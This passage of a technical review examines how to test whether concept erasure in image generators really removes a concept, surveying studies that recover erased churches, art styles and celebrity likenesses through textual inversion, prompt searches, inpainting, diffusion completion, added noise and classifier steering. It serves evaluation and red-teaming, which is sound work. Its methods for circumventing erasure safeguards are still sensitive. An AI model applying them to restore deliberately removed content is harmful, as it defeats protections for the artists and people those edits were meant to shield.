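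Distance matters for a similar reason. If codes come from a standard normal distribution, their projections on any fixed unit vector are also standard normal. Only about one random code in 740 lies more than three units out in that direction, and one in 32,000 more than four. Training on random codes rarely reaches that far, so fringes may survive there after they have vanished from ordinary samples. Images from distant codes are also more likely to be distorted, so testers should report how often fringes appear and the image quality at each distance, for both the unlearned model and the reference.

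One can also start from a real photograph and use GAN inversion to look for a latent code from which the generator reproduces it. *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (2025) divides the methods into optimisation, which often takes thousands of updates per picture; encoders, which predict the code in a single pass; and hybrids of the two. To test whether a model has forgotten glasses, one could invert photographs of people wearing them.

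The tester can invert either the original generator or the edited one. A code computed with the original model shows what the edit did at one known point in the latent space. Searching for a new code with the edited model tests whether it can draw that face with glasses from any point, which is a much harder test for the edit to pass. That search also needs a reference model for comparison. The choice of latent space also matters. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) finds that inverting into a space called W+ allows cleaner swaps of attributes such as glasses than inverting into other StyleGAN spaces, but gives slightly worse reconstructions.

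Attributes are also entangled with one another. Moon and colleagues asked 13 people to mark generated faces with glasses, then unlearned glasses from StyleGAN separately for each person. Participants then looked through 500 mixed images from the two models and found glasses, on average, in about 48 from the original and three from the unlearned one. But when they compared pairs of faces made from the same code, they judged that only the glasses had changed in 45% of cases, that one or two other features had changed in 43%, and that more than two had changed in 12%. Moon and colleagues attribute this to age, because people with glasses in the training photographs tend to be older.

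The direction for glasses can also include age if the two are correlated. In a simple example, each face has a glasses coordinate (1 with glasses, 0 without) and an age coordinate (1 for old, 0 for young). If 70% of people with glasses are old and 30% of people without glasses are old, the difference of means is (1, 0.4). Moving a face back along this direction removes its glasses and also makes it younger. Without normalisation, which doesn't change the order of the scores, an old person with glasses scores 1.4 and a young person with glasses scores 1.0, both above the threshold of 0.7, while an old person without glasses scores 0.4.

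Young people with glasses are therefore closer to the threshold than old people with glasses. Real faces vary around these averages, so more of the young people with glasses will fall below the threshold, where the training target preserves their glasses. More old people without glasses will fall above it and be made to look somewhat younger. Neither error is visible in an overall glasses rate. A tester should count glasses separately among young and old faces, and could compute the direction from groups matched for age.

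### Newer work on attributes and identities

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, take a different approach, which doesn't need a latent direction. They keep training the model on the images it should retain, and add a penalty when the gradient for those images is aligned with the gradient for the images to forget:

loss = loss on retained images + β cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they are at right angles, a small step that improves the retained images leaves the others about as badly modelled as before.

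One of their models, a VAE for handwritten digits, uses codes of only two numbers, so they could draw a map of the whole latent space. The region for the digit 1 shares its longest border with the region for 8. After the edit to forget 1, 8 was the most common output from codes that had previously produced a 1.

On faces, Mandal and Gottwald used the method to forget the dataset's "male" label and, separately, glasses. Entanglement appeared again. Removing "male" also broadened the smiles, which they attribute to women smiling more in photographs. Removing dark glasses sometimes left dark patches around the eyes.

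They did test recovery, but by changing the weights instead of the latent code. They fine-tuned each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 images of the forgotten class, and did the same to a reference model trained only on the retained images. They then divided each unlearned model's rise in the forgotten class by the reference's rise. On faces, the models from all four methods recovered faster than the reference, with ratios from 1.33 to 1.53. Moon and colleagues' method, which they had re-run, scored 1.44. On digits, every method scored below a third, and Moon and colleagues' scored 0.26.

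Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the face models still encode what they were meant to forget, and that resistance to relearning depends heavily on the dataset. Both conclusions rest on one run per model and 128 generated images per measurement. The four face ratios also share a denominator, so if the reference learned slowly in its single run, all four would be too high. On digits, gradient ascent scored zero, but it had also wrecked the model's ability to generate other digits, so the model's failure to relearn is poor evidence of selective forgetting.

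Work on removing identities mostly tests only fixed codes. *LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) edits EG3D, a GAN that can draw a face from several angles. It finds the code that reproduces a photograph of the person, then picks a target code on the opposite side of the average face. It then trains small added layers so that the person's code and nearby codes produce the target's face. A face-recognition network scores the similarity between images made from the same codes before and after the edit. The similarity was 0.00 for the original photograph and 0.18 for other photographs of the same person.

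The second score is more useful because it tests codes that weren't used in the edit. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the test codes, the scores barely changed. But adding random noise is a much weaker test than optimising a code to bring the person back, which none of these tests does. By contrast, *TINA+* (2026) reports that inverting photographs in diffusion models recovered three celebrities in 94% to 98% of cases after ESD had erased them.

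*SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also works with EG3D and removes up to 200 identities by giving each one its own replacement face. Sixty people tried to match photographs to the edited models' outputs. For most forgotten identities, 80% to 100% of participants failed, both with SUGAR and with GUIDE, an earlier method that sends forgotten faces towards an average one. But for people the models were supposed to keep, participants succeeded 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. Without the test on retained faces, the damage GUIDE did would have looked like successful forgetting. The study compares outputs from inverted photographs and does not search for latent codes that restore a forgotten face.

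In LEGATO, Chen and colleagues freeze all the original weights and train only the added layers, so anyone who has the weights can restore the original generator exactly, without a search, by deleting those layers. *IREU* (2026), a method for portrait generators that take a photograph as input, fine-tunes only the image encoder and leaves the generator unchanged. Both methods therefore suppress the concept without removing it from the generator, however low the similarity scores fall.

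## Searching for a prompt or text embedding that brings the concept back

A text-to-image model has two inputs, the starting noise and the text, and most tests of erasure search for text that brings the concept back. Many erasure methods change how the model responds to certain words, so a different text input may still produce the erased concept, such as a church. Testers can look for that input among real words or among the vectors that represent words in the text encoder. Vectors are easier to search because testers can adjust them by small amounts.

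### Learning a new word from pictures

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion to let people put their own objects, such as a mug or toy, into generated pictures. A text encoder first looks up a vector for each word, or piece of a word, in the prompt. Gal and colleagues added a made-up word and learned a vector for it from three to five photographs of the object, without changing the rest of the model.

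To test an edit that erases churches, a tester does the same with the edited model and photographs of churches. At each training step, the tester compresses a photograph to a latent, adds random noise n to it, and puts the new word into a neutral sentence such as "a photo of ...". The edited model then predicts the noise. The optimiser looks for

v* = the vector v that minimises the average of ‖n − ε′(zₜ, c(v))‖²,

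where zₜ is the noisy latent, c(v) is the text encoder's output for the sentence, and ε′ is the edited model's prediction. The average runs over photographs, noise levels and sentences. Only v changes. The text encoder, U-Net and VAE stay frozen. Afterwards the tester puts v* into prompts, generates images from fresh random noise and runs a detector on them.

The photographs change v but not the model's weights. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, v is a list of 768 numbers, which can hold up to 12,288 bits at 16-bit precision. A real word chosen from the encoder's vocabulary of about 49,000 entries conveys less than 16 bits. The embedding is far too small to store 30 photographs, but it could describe a church in much more detail than the word "church" does.

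A simplified version of UCE shows how a new vector can undo an edit without describing anything. Let c and b be the vectors for "church" and "barn" as they reach cross-attention, W the original matrix that turns them into values, and W′ the edited matrix. A perfect edit would give W′c = Wb. Suppose the least-squares solution gets only nine-tenths of the way:

W′c = 0.9Wb + 0.1Wc, and W′b = Wb.

The vector v = 10c − 9b then gives

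W′v = 9Wb + Wc − 9Wb = Wc,

which is exactly the signal that "church" used to send. No real word has this vector, but an optimiser might find it. (In the actual model, v first passes through the text encoder, which limits what can reach cross-attention.) The U-Net would then draw the church from what it had already learned. In a model that had never seen churches, the same signal would be useless.

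### Seven erasure methods, one kind of attack

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) ran this test on all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of by September 2023. ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia and Ablating Concepts change the weights, while Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion only alter the guidance during sampling. Pham and colleagues used 6 example images for each art style, 30 for each object and 25 for each person.

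A classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 9.9% of images across the seven methods when the prompt named it, and in 57.9% after textual inversion. It recognised the object in 77.9% of the unedited model's images when the prompt named it. For the likenesses of two actors, the average rose from 8.2% to 65.6%, compared with 90.9% for the unedited model. Fifty people rated on a five-point scale how well pictures matched an artist's style, and the average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

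Developers had been presenting a low rate of generating a concept from its name as a sign that the concept was gone from the model's weights. The study changed what counted as evidence of erasure by showing that the same weights could still produce the concept. According to *TINA+*, developers responded to text-based attacks with methods such as RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO.

Pham and colleagues write that all seven methods can be fully circumvented. This is true of every method for at least one concept, but not of every combination of method and concept. After Forget-Me-Not, textual inversion recovered parachutes in 93.4% of images and churches in none. In the conference version of the paper, Pham and colleagues (2024) note that the Forget-Me-Not models that resisted the attack were also bad at drawing unrelated things. In other cases there was little to recover. After Selective Amnesia,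 56.2% of images still showed churches before any search, and the unedited model produced a recognisable cassette player only 6.4% of the time.

Some recovered rates were higher than the unedited model's. ESD's church model reached 87.4% with the learned vector, while the original model reached 79.6% with the word. People also rated the recovered art styles as closer to the artist's work than the original model's images. The example images must therefore contribute something, if only by specifying a more typical church than the word does. Running textual inversion on the unedited model with the same images would give a fair ceiling for the test.

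Pham and colleagues also tested vectors learned on edited models in the original model, and they produced Van Gogh's style there too. This makes it less likely that the search had found vectors that work only in the edited model. They interpret the edits as a kind of input filter that lowers the probability of the concept for some text inputs while leaving it high for others.

### Is the vector teaching the model the concept?

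If textual inversion can get a model to generate one person's mug, it might also get a model that contains no information about churches to generate a church. Pham and colleagues ran two checks for this.

In the first check, they used textual inversion to try to learn embeddings for four film characters with the original Stable Diffusion. An image search of LAION-5B, a collection of the kind used to train the model, found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, but few or none of Gwen Stacy and none of Spiderman 2099, whose film came out after the collection did. Textual inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099 than for the other two. In the second check, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one of them without any zeros. When they tried to learn a zero, the results were worse with the model trained without zeros.

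Both checks support the test, but they provide only example pictures, not recovery rates. "Worse" results could also include partial successes. If textual inversion gave a recognisable Gwen Stacy one time in five, some of the recoveries from edited models could be spurious too. A small model trained only on digits also has few parts to combine, whereas a large model without churches could still generate towers and arched windows.

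*Opt-In Art* includes a check on a much larger model, the one trained almost entirely on photographs. Textual inversion on Van Gogh's paintings failed to produce his style in this model, although it worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training small added weights on the same few paintings did produce the style. So for this style, a word vector seems too weak to teach a model what it lacks. This is the best evidence that a successful textual inversion reveals something already in the model.

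This result covers only one style and was judged by eye. The photograph-only model was also trained on about 9 million images, against 600 million for Stable Diffusion, and uses a different text encoder, so textual inversion might work badly on it for reasons unrelated to art. Running the same search for an object that appears in its training photographs would show whether it does. If the search recovered the object but not Van Gogh's style, the failure would be much more informative.

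The result may not carry over to other concepts either. A painter's brushwork is far from anything in a photograph, but a particular face, like a new mug, is a new combination of features that the model has drawn many times. Gal and colleagues reported in 2022 that textual inversion did not preserve people's identity well, but they used an older model. For the actors, a useful control would be to run textual inversion on photographs of consenting people who do not appear in the training data and score the results with a face-recognition network. If the likenesses were as good as those of the erased actors, the 65.6% would be little evidence of what the edits had left behind.

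The tester can run this kind of control without a reference model, by testing the edited model on something that model has never learned. A reference model would be better, because the tester could then use the erased concept itself and the same example images on both models. Only the churches that the edited model produced beyond the reference model's rate would then be evidence of surviving knowledge.

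### Comparing newer edits

Lu and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on ten objects and three art styles, using 100 example images for each vector. They also ran UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for a prompt made of actual words or word pieces. The table gives the share of images in which the classifier found the erased concept. It covers only the objects because they used CLIP scores for the styles.

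| Edit | Concept's name | Textual inversion | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% |

When the prompt is the concept's name, the seven edits score within five percentage points of one another, but under textual inversion their scores span 70 points. The three that modify only cross-attention (UCE, ESD-x and RECE) do worst, which fits the idea that these edits mainly cut the connection between the word and the picture. RECE's result is the most surprising of the three, because the method repeatedly searches for embeddings that still produce the concept. It holds up well against the prompt search, but textual inversion, which can use any embedding, recovers the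 object in more than half the images.

Lu and colleagues give no textual inversion result for the unedited model or for a model that never learned the concepts, so the table has no upper or lower reference point. The low figures for gradient ascent and STEREO help a little, because they show that optimizing a vector on 100 photographs does not produce the object from every diffusion model. But those two edits also do the most damage to unrelated concepts, so the resulting models are poor substitutes for one that never learned the concept.

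The figures also depend heavily on how the testers ran the search. Nine of the ten objects are the same as in the 2023 study by Pham and colleagues. After textual inversion, that study found averages of 60.1% for ESD-u and 59.4% for UCE, while Lu and colleagues found 31.8% and 71.2%. Pham and colleagues used 30 images and 1,000 steps, and Lu and colleagues used 100 images and 3,000 steps with a learning rate a tenth as large. The training of the edits may have differed too. The two studies disagree about whether UCE is much easier to get around than ESD-u, so these percentages are not fixed properties of the methods.

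### Searching among real words

Prompt searches matter more than embedding searches for hosted services, where users can type words but usually can't insert vectors. They also remove some of the doubt about whether the search itself taught the model the concept, since a short string of existing words carries much less information than an embedding of 768 freely chosen numbers. A typical search changes a prompt's words a little at a time and keeps the changes that bring the edited model closer to drawing the concept. The resulting prompt often makes no sense to a person.

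Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, ran three such searches on the same edited models. The table gives the recovery rates for two concepts. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are earlier searches, and the last column is for the paper's own method.

| Edit and concept | No search | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | New search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
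| ESD, Van Gogh | 3.4% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 64.0% |
| AdvUnlearn, Van Gogh | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 33.0% |
| ESD, church | 20.2% | 24.6% | 4.8% | 75.2% |
| AdvUnlearn, church | 1.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 57.0% |
| Scissorhands, church | 1.0% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 8.6% |

The third search produced churches in 57% of images from an AdvUnlearn model. A tester who ran only the first two would have concluded that AdvUnlearn's edits were robust. For the ESD church model, UnlearnDiffAtk did worse than no search, so it can't have come close to the best available prompt. Lu and colleagues also used UnlearnDiffAtk, so their prompt-search column may understate what a better search would find.

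Beerens and colleagues had an interest in making their own method look good and may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. Their detector also has to pick the best match from a fixed list of classes, which could produce false positives when a picture shows none of them. The last row suggests this was not a major problem. If the search or the detector produced churches regardless of the model, the rate for Scissorhands, which also fine-tunes the weights, should have been high as well.

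Beerens and colleagues searched over vectors instead of words and found vectors that recovered the concept near any random starting point. They take this as a sign that the edits are fragile, but it could equally reflect how flexible the vectors are. Searching from the same starting points for something the model never learned would help show which explanation is right.

### When the search finds nothing

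A search can fail even when the concept is still in the model, and the clearest example is in the 2023 study by Pham and colleagues. Negative Prompt steers Stable Diffusion's sampler away from a named concept without changing any of the model's weights, so the concept remains intact. Ordinary textual inversion still failed to bring it back. Pham and colleagues had to change the training objective to cancel the altered guidance, and they then recovered objects in 76.2% of images.

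Textual inversion may also have failed to find the best vector for the model erased with gradient ascent. When Lu and colleagues prompted this model with the concept's name, its images had an average CLIP score of 24.3. With the learned vector the score was 22.7, so the images matched the concept less well than those made with the ordinary word. The prompt search also produced the object in 6.5% of images, compared with 0.6% for textual inversion. Textual inversion trains the vector to predict noise accurately on the example images, and on a badly damaged model this may not lead to a vector that generates the concept.

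Developers can also harden a model against text searches. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested one prompt search on three edits. The search raised the recovery rate from 26.5% to 66.7% for ESD and from 18.5% to 36.9% for UCE, but the rate stayed at about 15% for Receler, whose developers had trained it against adversarial prompts. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) searches the embeddings around the concept's name before the edit, so that the edit can cover the weakest points. Such training can lower the recovery rate by making the model stop responding to more text inputs, even if it can still draw the concept. *TINA+* reports recovering concepts from models built to resist these searches, without using any text.

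A failed search is stronger evidence that the concept is gone if the same settings succeed on a model known to contain it. Testers should run the search on the unedited model first, and on a model with a weak edit if they have one. They should also try several starting points and report the final training loss for each, since the search can get stuck from one starting point but not from another.

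### Attempts, examples and held-out images

The more attempts a probe gets, the more likely it is to succeed by chance. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a church in 2% of images, and a tester counts the probe as successful if any of 40 images passes. The chance of a false success is then 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Picking the best image by eye has a similar effect. Gal and colleagues generated 16 candidates for many of the pictures in their paper and chose the best. This is reasonable when showing what a tool can do, but it would inflate a recovery rate. A tester should report every image from every run, or give the control the same number of tries.

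More example images generally make the search stronger, because they help separate the concept, such as a church, from the sky behind it. A failed search is therefore better evidence of forgetting if it used 100 examples rather than three, while a successful search is better evidence that the concept remains if it used fewer. Testers could plot the recovery rate against the number of examples for the edited model and a control. If the edited model needs far fewer examples than the control, it probably retains some information about the concept.

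A vector may also record particular pictures. Weng and colleagues learn a separate vector from each reference image, so a recovered aeroplane's pose and background could come from that image. In a related result, Gal and colleagues found that using several vectors for one concept barely improved the likeness but made it much harder to place the object in new scenes. Pham and colleagues tested for this and found that their recovered concepts adapted to new scenes about as well with the edited models as with the original.

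Held-out images give a more direct check. The tester learns v* from some photographs of churches, then measures how well the edited model predicts noise on others, both with v* in the prompt and with an empty prompt. If v* improves predictions only on the photographs used to learn it, the vector has encoded those particular pictures. If it also improves predictions on the unseen photographs, it has captured something the churches share. Running the same comparison on a control model would show how much of that could come from the vector alone.

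## Supplying part of an image or changing the sampling process

A tester can change how the model generates an image while keeping the edited weights and an ordinary prompt, such as "a picture of a church". Two such probes give the model part of a picture to finish. Two others change the sampling steps, one by adding noise and the other by steering the latent with a separately trained classifier. Lu and colleagues ran these probes on the same edited models they had tested with text searches. The recovery rates below cover their ten object classes.

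### Filling in a masked picture

In inpainting, the tester cuts a region out of a picture and has the model fill it. In a common version, the sampler puts random noise in the hole and denoises the whole latent. After every step, it overwrites everything outside the hole with the original picture, noised to the matching level. The network therefore receives the surroundings as input at every step, and what it generates has to fit both them and the prompt. A model with no remaining knowledge of churches should do poorly at filling in the missing middle of one.

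Lu and colleagues generated pictures of each concept with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, at 512 by 512 pixels, and covered the central 225 by 225 pixel square. The table gives the share of filled pictures in which the classifier recognised the object, and the CLIP score of the filled square alone. The last two columns are for the completion probe, described below.

| Model | Inpainting, whole picture | Inpainting, CLIP in the square | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps |
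|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.7% | 29.5 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 26.8 | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 23.9 | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vector | 66.8% | 25.9 | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The whole-picture rates may overstate how often the edited models drew the object, because the square covers only 19% of the picture and the classifier's input includes the rest. If there is a steeple above the square and a graveyard below it, the classifier may label the picture a church whatever the model draws in between. Without this problem, the rates would suggest that every edit failed, since these models drew the object in at most 4.4% of images when prompted with its name.

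Interpreting the rates requires knowing how often the classifier recognises the object when the filling contributes nothing. If that floor is 60%, gradient ascent's rate would be about a tenth of the way from the floor to the unedited model's rate, and UCE's about halfway. If the floor is 40%, they would be 58% and 77% of the way. A tester could estimate the floor by filling the square with a simple algorithm that only extends nearby colours and textures, then running the same classifier.

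Scoring only the square with CLIP avoids this problem and changes the ranking. ESD-u, which is close to UCE on the whole-picture measure, has the second-lowest score inside the square. In their earlier workshop paper, Lu and colleagues treated poor inpainting as a sign that an edit had destroyed the concept. The later scores do not fit that interpretation well. Lu and colleagues say ESD-u mostly avoids concepts, yet it fills the square worse than gradient ascent does, while task vectors score within one point of UCE. The inpainting pipeline was also based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the edits were made to version 1.4, which is another reason to give small differences little weight.

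A model may be able to fill a hole in an image well with little knowledge of the concept. Lu and colleagues show that the task vector model, which resists textual inversion, fills in a recognisable *Starry Night* after being edited to erase Van Gogh's style. But the painting's swirls reach the edge of the hole on every side, so a model that is good at continuing patterns could extend them without having learned anything about Van Gogh. The result would be stronger evidence of remaining knowledge if the hole removed everything distinctive about the concept, or if a reference model filled the same hole badly.

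STEREO and gradient ascent also do the most damage to unrelated concepts, so a poor filling may reflect general damage to the model rather than forgetting. Testers can check for this by masking pictures of other objects. If a model trained to forget churches fills in an airliner as badly as it fills in a church, its failure on churches is weak evidence that it has forgotten them.

### Completing a picture that the original model began

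In diffusion completion, the unedited model starts generating an image of a church and the edited model finishes it. Lu and colleagues ran the unedited model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps, saved the unfinished latent, and ran the remaining steps with the edited model.

The methods' results differ clearly on this probe, unlike on inpainting. After the original model does 10 steps, UCE's models finish the object in 62.1% of images, while the gradient ascent models do so in only 3.2%. Lu and colleagues were surprised by the results for RECE and STEREO, which had both held up well against the prompt search. RECE reaches 36.5% after 5 steps, and STEREO rises from 3.2% after 5 steps to 21.2% after 10.

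The unfinished latent looks like noise but contains a lot of information. On Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, about 95% of its variance is still noise after 10 steps. The remaining 5%, spread over 16,384 numbers, can easily hold the outline of a building with a tower. Early steps tend to determine a picture's layout, and later steps its details. A successful completion therefore shows that the edited model can turn the outline of a church into a church, but not that it could have produced the outline.

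A model that had never seen a church might also finish one from an outline, since it would know about walls, roofs and windows. The gradient ascent results show that the outline does not make every model draw a church. General damage to those models cannot fully explain this, because the classifier still recognised unrelated objects in about half of their pictures. But gradient ascent trains a model to be bad at denoising pictures of churches, so it may pull the sampler away from an outline that a reference model would finish. The 3.2% for gradient ascent is therefore a poor estimate of what a model without the concept would do.

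If the original model runs none of the steps, the probe is the same as an ordinary prompt, and if it runs all 50, it makes the whole picture. Every method's recovery rate must climb between those ends, so a rise from 5 steps to 10 is not by itself a sign of hidden knowledge. A tester could plot the whole curve for the edited model and for a reference model given the same latents. If the edit left knowledge behind, the edited model's curve would rise earlier than the reference model's. Running the edited model with an empty prompt would also show how much of the recovery comes from the outline and how much from the word.

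### Adding noise during sampling

Diffusion samplers can be deterministic, so that the starting noise and prompt fix the final image, or they can add a little fresh noise after each denoising step. Lu and colleagues' noise probe adds more of this noise than usual and supplies no picture.

Let zₜ be the latent at step t, counting down to 0. Let e be the edited model's noise prediction, with guidance included, and aₜ the share of the latent's variance that is picture instead of noise at that step. The sampler first estimates the finished latent,

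ẑ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) e) / √aₜ,

and then moves to the next, slightly less noisy latent:

zₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ ẑ + √|1 − aₜ₋₁ − κσₜ²| e + κσₜ n.

Here n is fresh Gaussian noise, σₜ is the amount of noise an ordinary random sampler would add, and κ is a multiplier. Setting κ to 0 gives the deterministic sampler, and 1 gives the ordinary random one. Lu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1.85, above which the images became too noisy. Large values can make the quantity under the root negative, so Lu and colleagues take its absolute value.

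If e and n behave like independent noise with variance 1, the noise in the new latent has variance

1 − aₜ₋₁ + κ(κ − 1)σₜ²,

as long as the quantity inside the bars is positive. The network expects a variance of 1 − aₜ₋₁. For κ above 1, it therefore receives a latent noisier than the ones it saw in training at that step, and it has more freedom to decide what the picture shows. An edit that gently steers the sampler away from churches may not keep it away if noise repeatedly knocks the latent off course.

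Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives an edited model a nonzero chance of drawing the concept. They assume that the model still contains traces of the concept, which is what the probe is meant to test. A nonzero chance is also very weak evidence, because the starting noise is Gaussian and can already take any value, so even a model that never learned churches might have a nonzero chance of drawing one. The evidence therefore has to come from how often churches appear.

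With the probe, the classifier found the object in 30.7% of images for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u, 21.9% for UCE, 13.0% for RECE, 11.0% for task vectors, 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. Part of this rise occurs without unusual amounts of noise. With an ordinary random sampler, ESD-x reached 20.6%, UCE 18.3% and ESD-u 13.8%, whereas deterministic sampling produced the concepts close to 0% of the time. A user who picked a different sampler might therefore see a concept that had seemed absent. If so, these edits fail even the least demanding standard, and testers should check the common samplers before trying more elaborate tests.

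The comparison's other measure, the CLIP score, appears to contain a copying error. The appendix lists scores of 27.99, 30.56 and 30.65 for the noise probe on ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE, which are exactly the scores Lu and colleagues reported for textual inversion in the workshop paper. The main results give 27.7, 28.0 and 27.8, so the gain in CLIP score is smaller than the appendix suggests.

### Keeping the best of several runs

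Lu and colleagues gave the noise probe 24 attempts at each prompt by combining six values of κ with four slight rescalings of the added noise. They used CLIP to choose the image that best matched the concept's name and counted only that image. Their earlier workshop paper describes five runs per prompt, yet its CLIP scores agree with the later ones to the first decimal, so it is unclear how many runs were behind the published scores.

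If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose an edited model draws a detectable church in 4% of single runs. In a control model that never learned churches, chance arrangements and detector errors produce a positive in 1% of runs. The table shows the results if the tester keeps a successful image whenever there is one.

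| Runs per prompt | Edited model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 4.9% |
| 24 | 62.5% | 21.4% |

Neither model changes between rows. A tester who gave the edited model 24 runs per prompt and the control one run would report 62.5% against 1%. A fair comparison gives both models the same number of runs, which yields 62.5% against 21.4% with 24 runs, or 4% against 1% with one. Even a fair comparison becomes useless with a very large number of runs, because both rates approach 100%. After 200 runs per prompt, the control would reach 87%.

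In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, a study mainly of internal activations, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) also measured how much the extra runs matter. They ran the noise probe on 67 combinations of a concept and an edit. A single run at the default setting recovered the concept in about 4% of cases on average (9% for objects, none for art styles). Keeping the best result from 24 settings raised the average to 39%.

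Picking the best of 24 runs could by itself explain all of that increase. If every case had the same 4% chance, the best of 24 independent runs would succeed 62.5% of the time. If a tenth of the cases had a 40% chance and the rest had none, the single-run average would still be 4%, but the best of 24 would succeed only about 10% of the time. The observed 39% lies between those figures. The 24 runs used different settings, so stronger noise may also have helped, but we can't separate its effect from that of the extra attempts using the two averages alone.

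When the best of 24 attempts was kept, the probe recovered cats from ESD-x in every test case but from UCE in only 8%, and it never recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD-x. So 24 attempts don't guarantee a success when the detector is strict. Shi and colleagues' criterion requires a rate at least 20 percentage points above a random control. By that criterion, the best of 24 recovered 38 of the 67 combinations, and a single run recovered one. However, the control was an average over single random changes to the activations, not the best of 24, so the count of 38 overstates the probe's success.

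The 4% is not directly comparable with the rates Lu and colleagues report. Shi and colleagues tested only prompts and starting noises for which the edited model had already failed to draw the concept, and they used different concepts and detectors. The probe is sensitive to software details. In their first attempt, a mismatch between samplers produced nearly blank images at the higher noise settings, and they had to regenerate them.

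How much selection raises the success rate depends on how well CLIP identifies successes. If CLIP's choice were unrelated to the classifier's result, picking one image from 24 would leave the rate at p. The formula applies only if CLIP always picks a success when one exists. For ESD-x, an ordinary random sampler gave 20.6%. If that rate came from single runs, perfect selection among 24 independent runs, each equally likely to succeed, would give more than 99%, but Lu and colleagues found 30.7%. Either CLIP often chose the wrong image, or a few prompts accounted for most of the successes, or the ordinary sampler also had several attempts.

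Two controls would settle most of this. The first runs the edited model 24 times with an ordinary sampler and fresh seeds, and uses CLIP to select the best image. If the noise probe does better than this control, the advantage comes from the extra noise and not from the extra attempts. The second runs the full probe, with the same 24 settings, selection and detector, on a model that never learned the concept. This shows how many of the recoveries would occur even in a model without the concept. Testers can also avoid selecting among several images by choosing one setting on a separate set of prompts, then generating a single image for each test prompt.

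### Steering with an outside classifier

For the conference version of their study, Lu and colleagues added a probe that steers the latent towards the concept. They trained a small classifier on noisy latents to estimate f(zₜ, t), the probability that an unfinished latent at step t is on its way to becoming, say, a church. It needs the step number because a church halfway through sampling looks quite different from a finished one. The loss for the answer "church" is

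L = −log f(zₜ, t),

and at every step the probe moves the latent in the direction that lowers it:

zₜ ← zₜ − λνₜ ∇L.

The gradient is with respect to the latent, νₜ is the current noise level, and λ sets the steering strength. The edited model then denoises the adjusted latent as usual, with its weights and prompt unchanged.

Guiding sampling with an outside classifier can help distinguish an edit that makes a generator avoid a concept from one that destroys it. If the edit has damaged only p(c|x), the generator's implicit classifier, the outside classifier can replace it. If the edit has lowered p(x), the unprompted probability, for images of churches, the same guidance should be less effective.

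The conference version of Lu and colleagues' study gives the following rates, according to a published summary.

| Edit | Added noise | Classifier | Classifier and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task vector | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

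With steering and noise together, UCE's models produce the object almost as often as the unedited model does with an ordinary prompt. More surprisingly, the classifier alone recovers the object in 30.2% of images from the task-vector models, compared with 6.2% for textual inversion and 6.1% for completion after 10 steps. Task vectors seem to leave more of the concept in the model than those two probes detected, unless the classifier is supplying what the model lacks.

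It might be, because someone has to train the classifier on examples of churches, and it then adjusts thousands of latent values at every step. The earlier idealised example, with scores of 1 for churches and 0.0001 for everything else, shows how much the strength of the steering matters. Suppose steering at strength s, a simplified version of λ, multiplies each image's unprompted probability by its score raised to the power s. If an avoidance edit leaves churches at one in a thousand unprompted images, strength 1 restores the original model's rate of about ten churches in eleven images. If a destructive edit has cut them to one in ten million, strength 1 produces a church only once in a thousand images. The probe is meant to detect this difference between the two edits, but at strength 2 the second model also draws a church about ten times in eleven.

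A reference model that draws something like a church once in ten million images, by putting a tower next to an arched window, would respond to strong steering in the same way. Strong steering can make rare combinations common whether or not the model learned them as a concept. Lu and colleagues also searched 24 strengths, so keeping the best image brings back the selection problem, and some of those strengths push much harder than others.

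The low rate for gradient ascent is inconclusive for the same reason as with completion. A fairer control would use the same classifier at the same strengths on a reference model in the same latent space. Where training one would take too much compute, small models like the digit generators trained with and without zeros would give a rough idea. If the classifier can make the model trained without zeros draw a zero at moderate strength, then getting a concept to appear at that strength is not evidence that a model remembers it.

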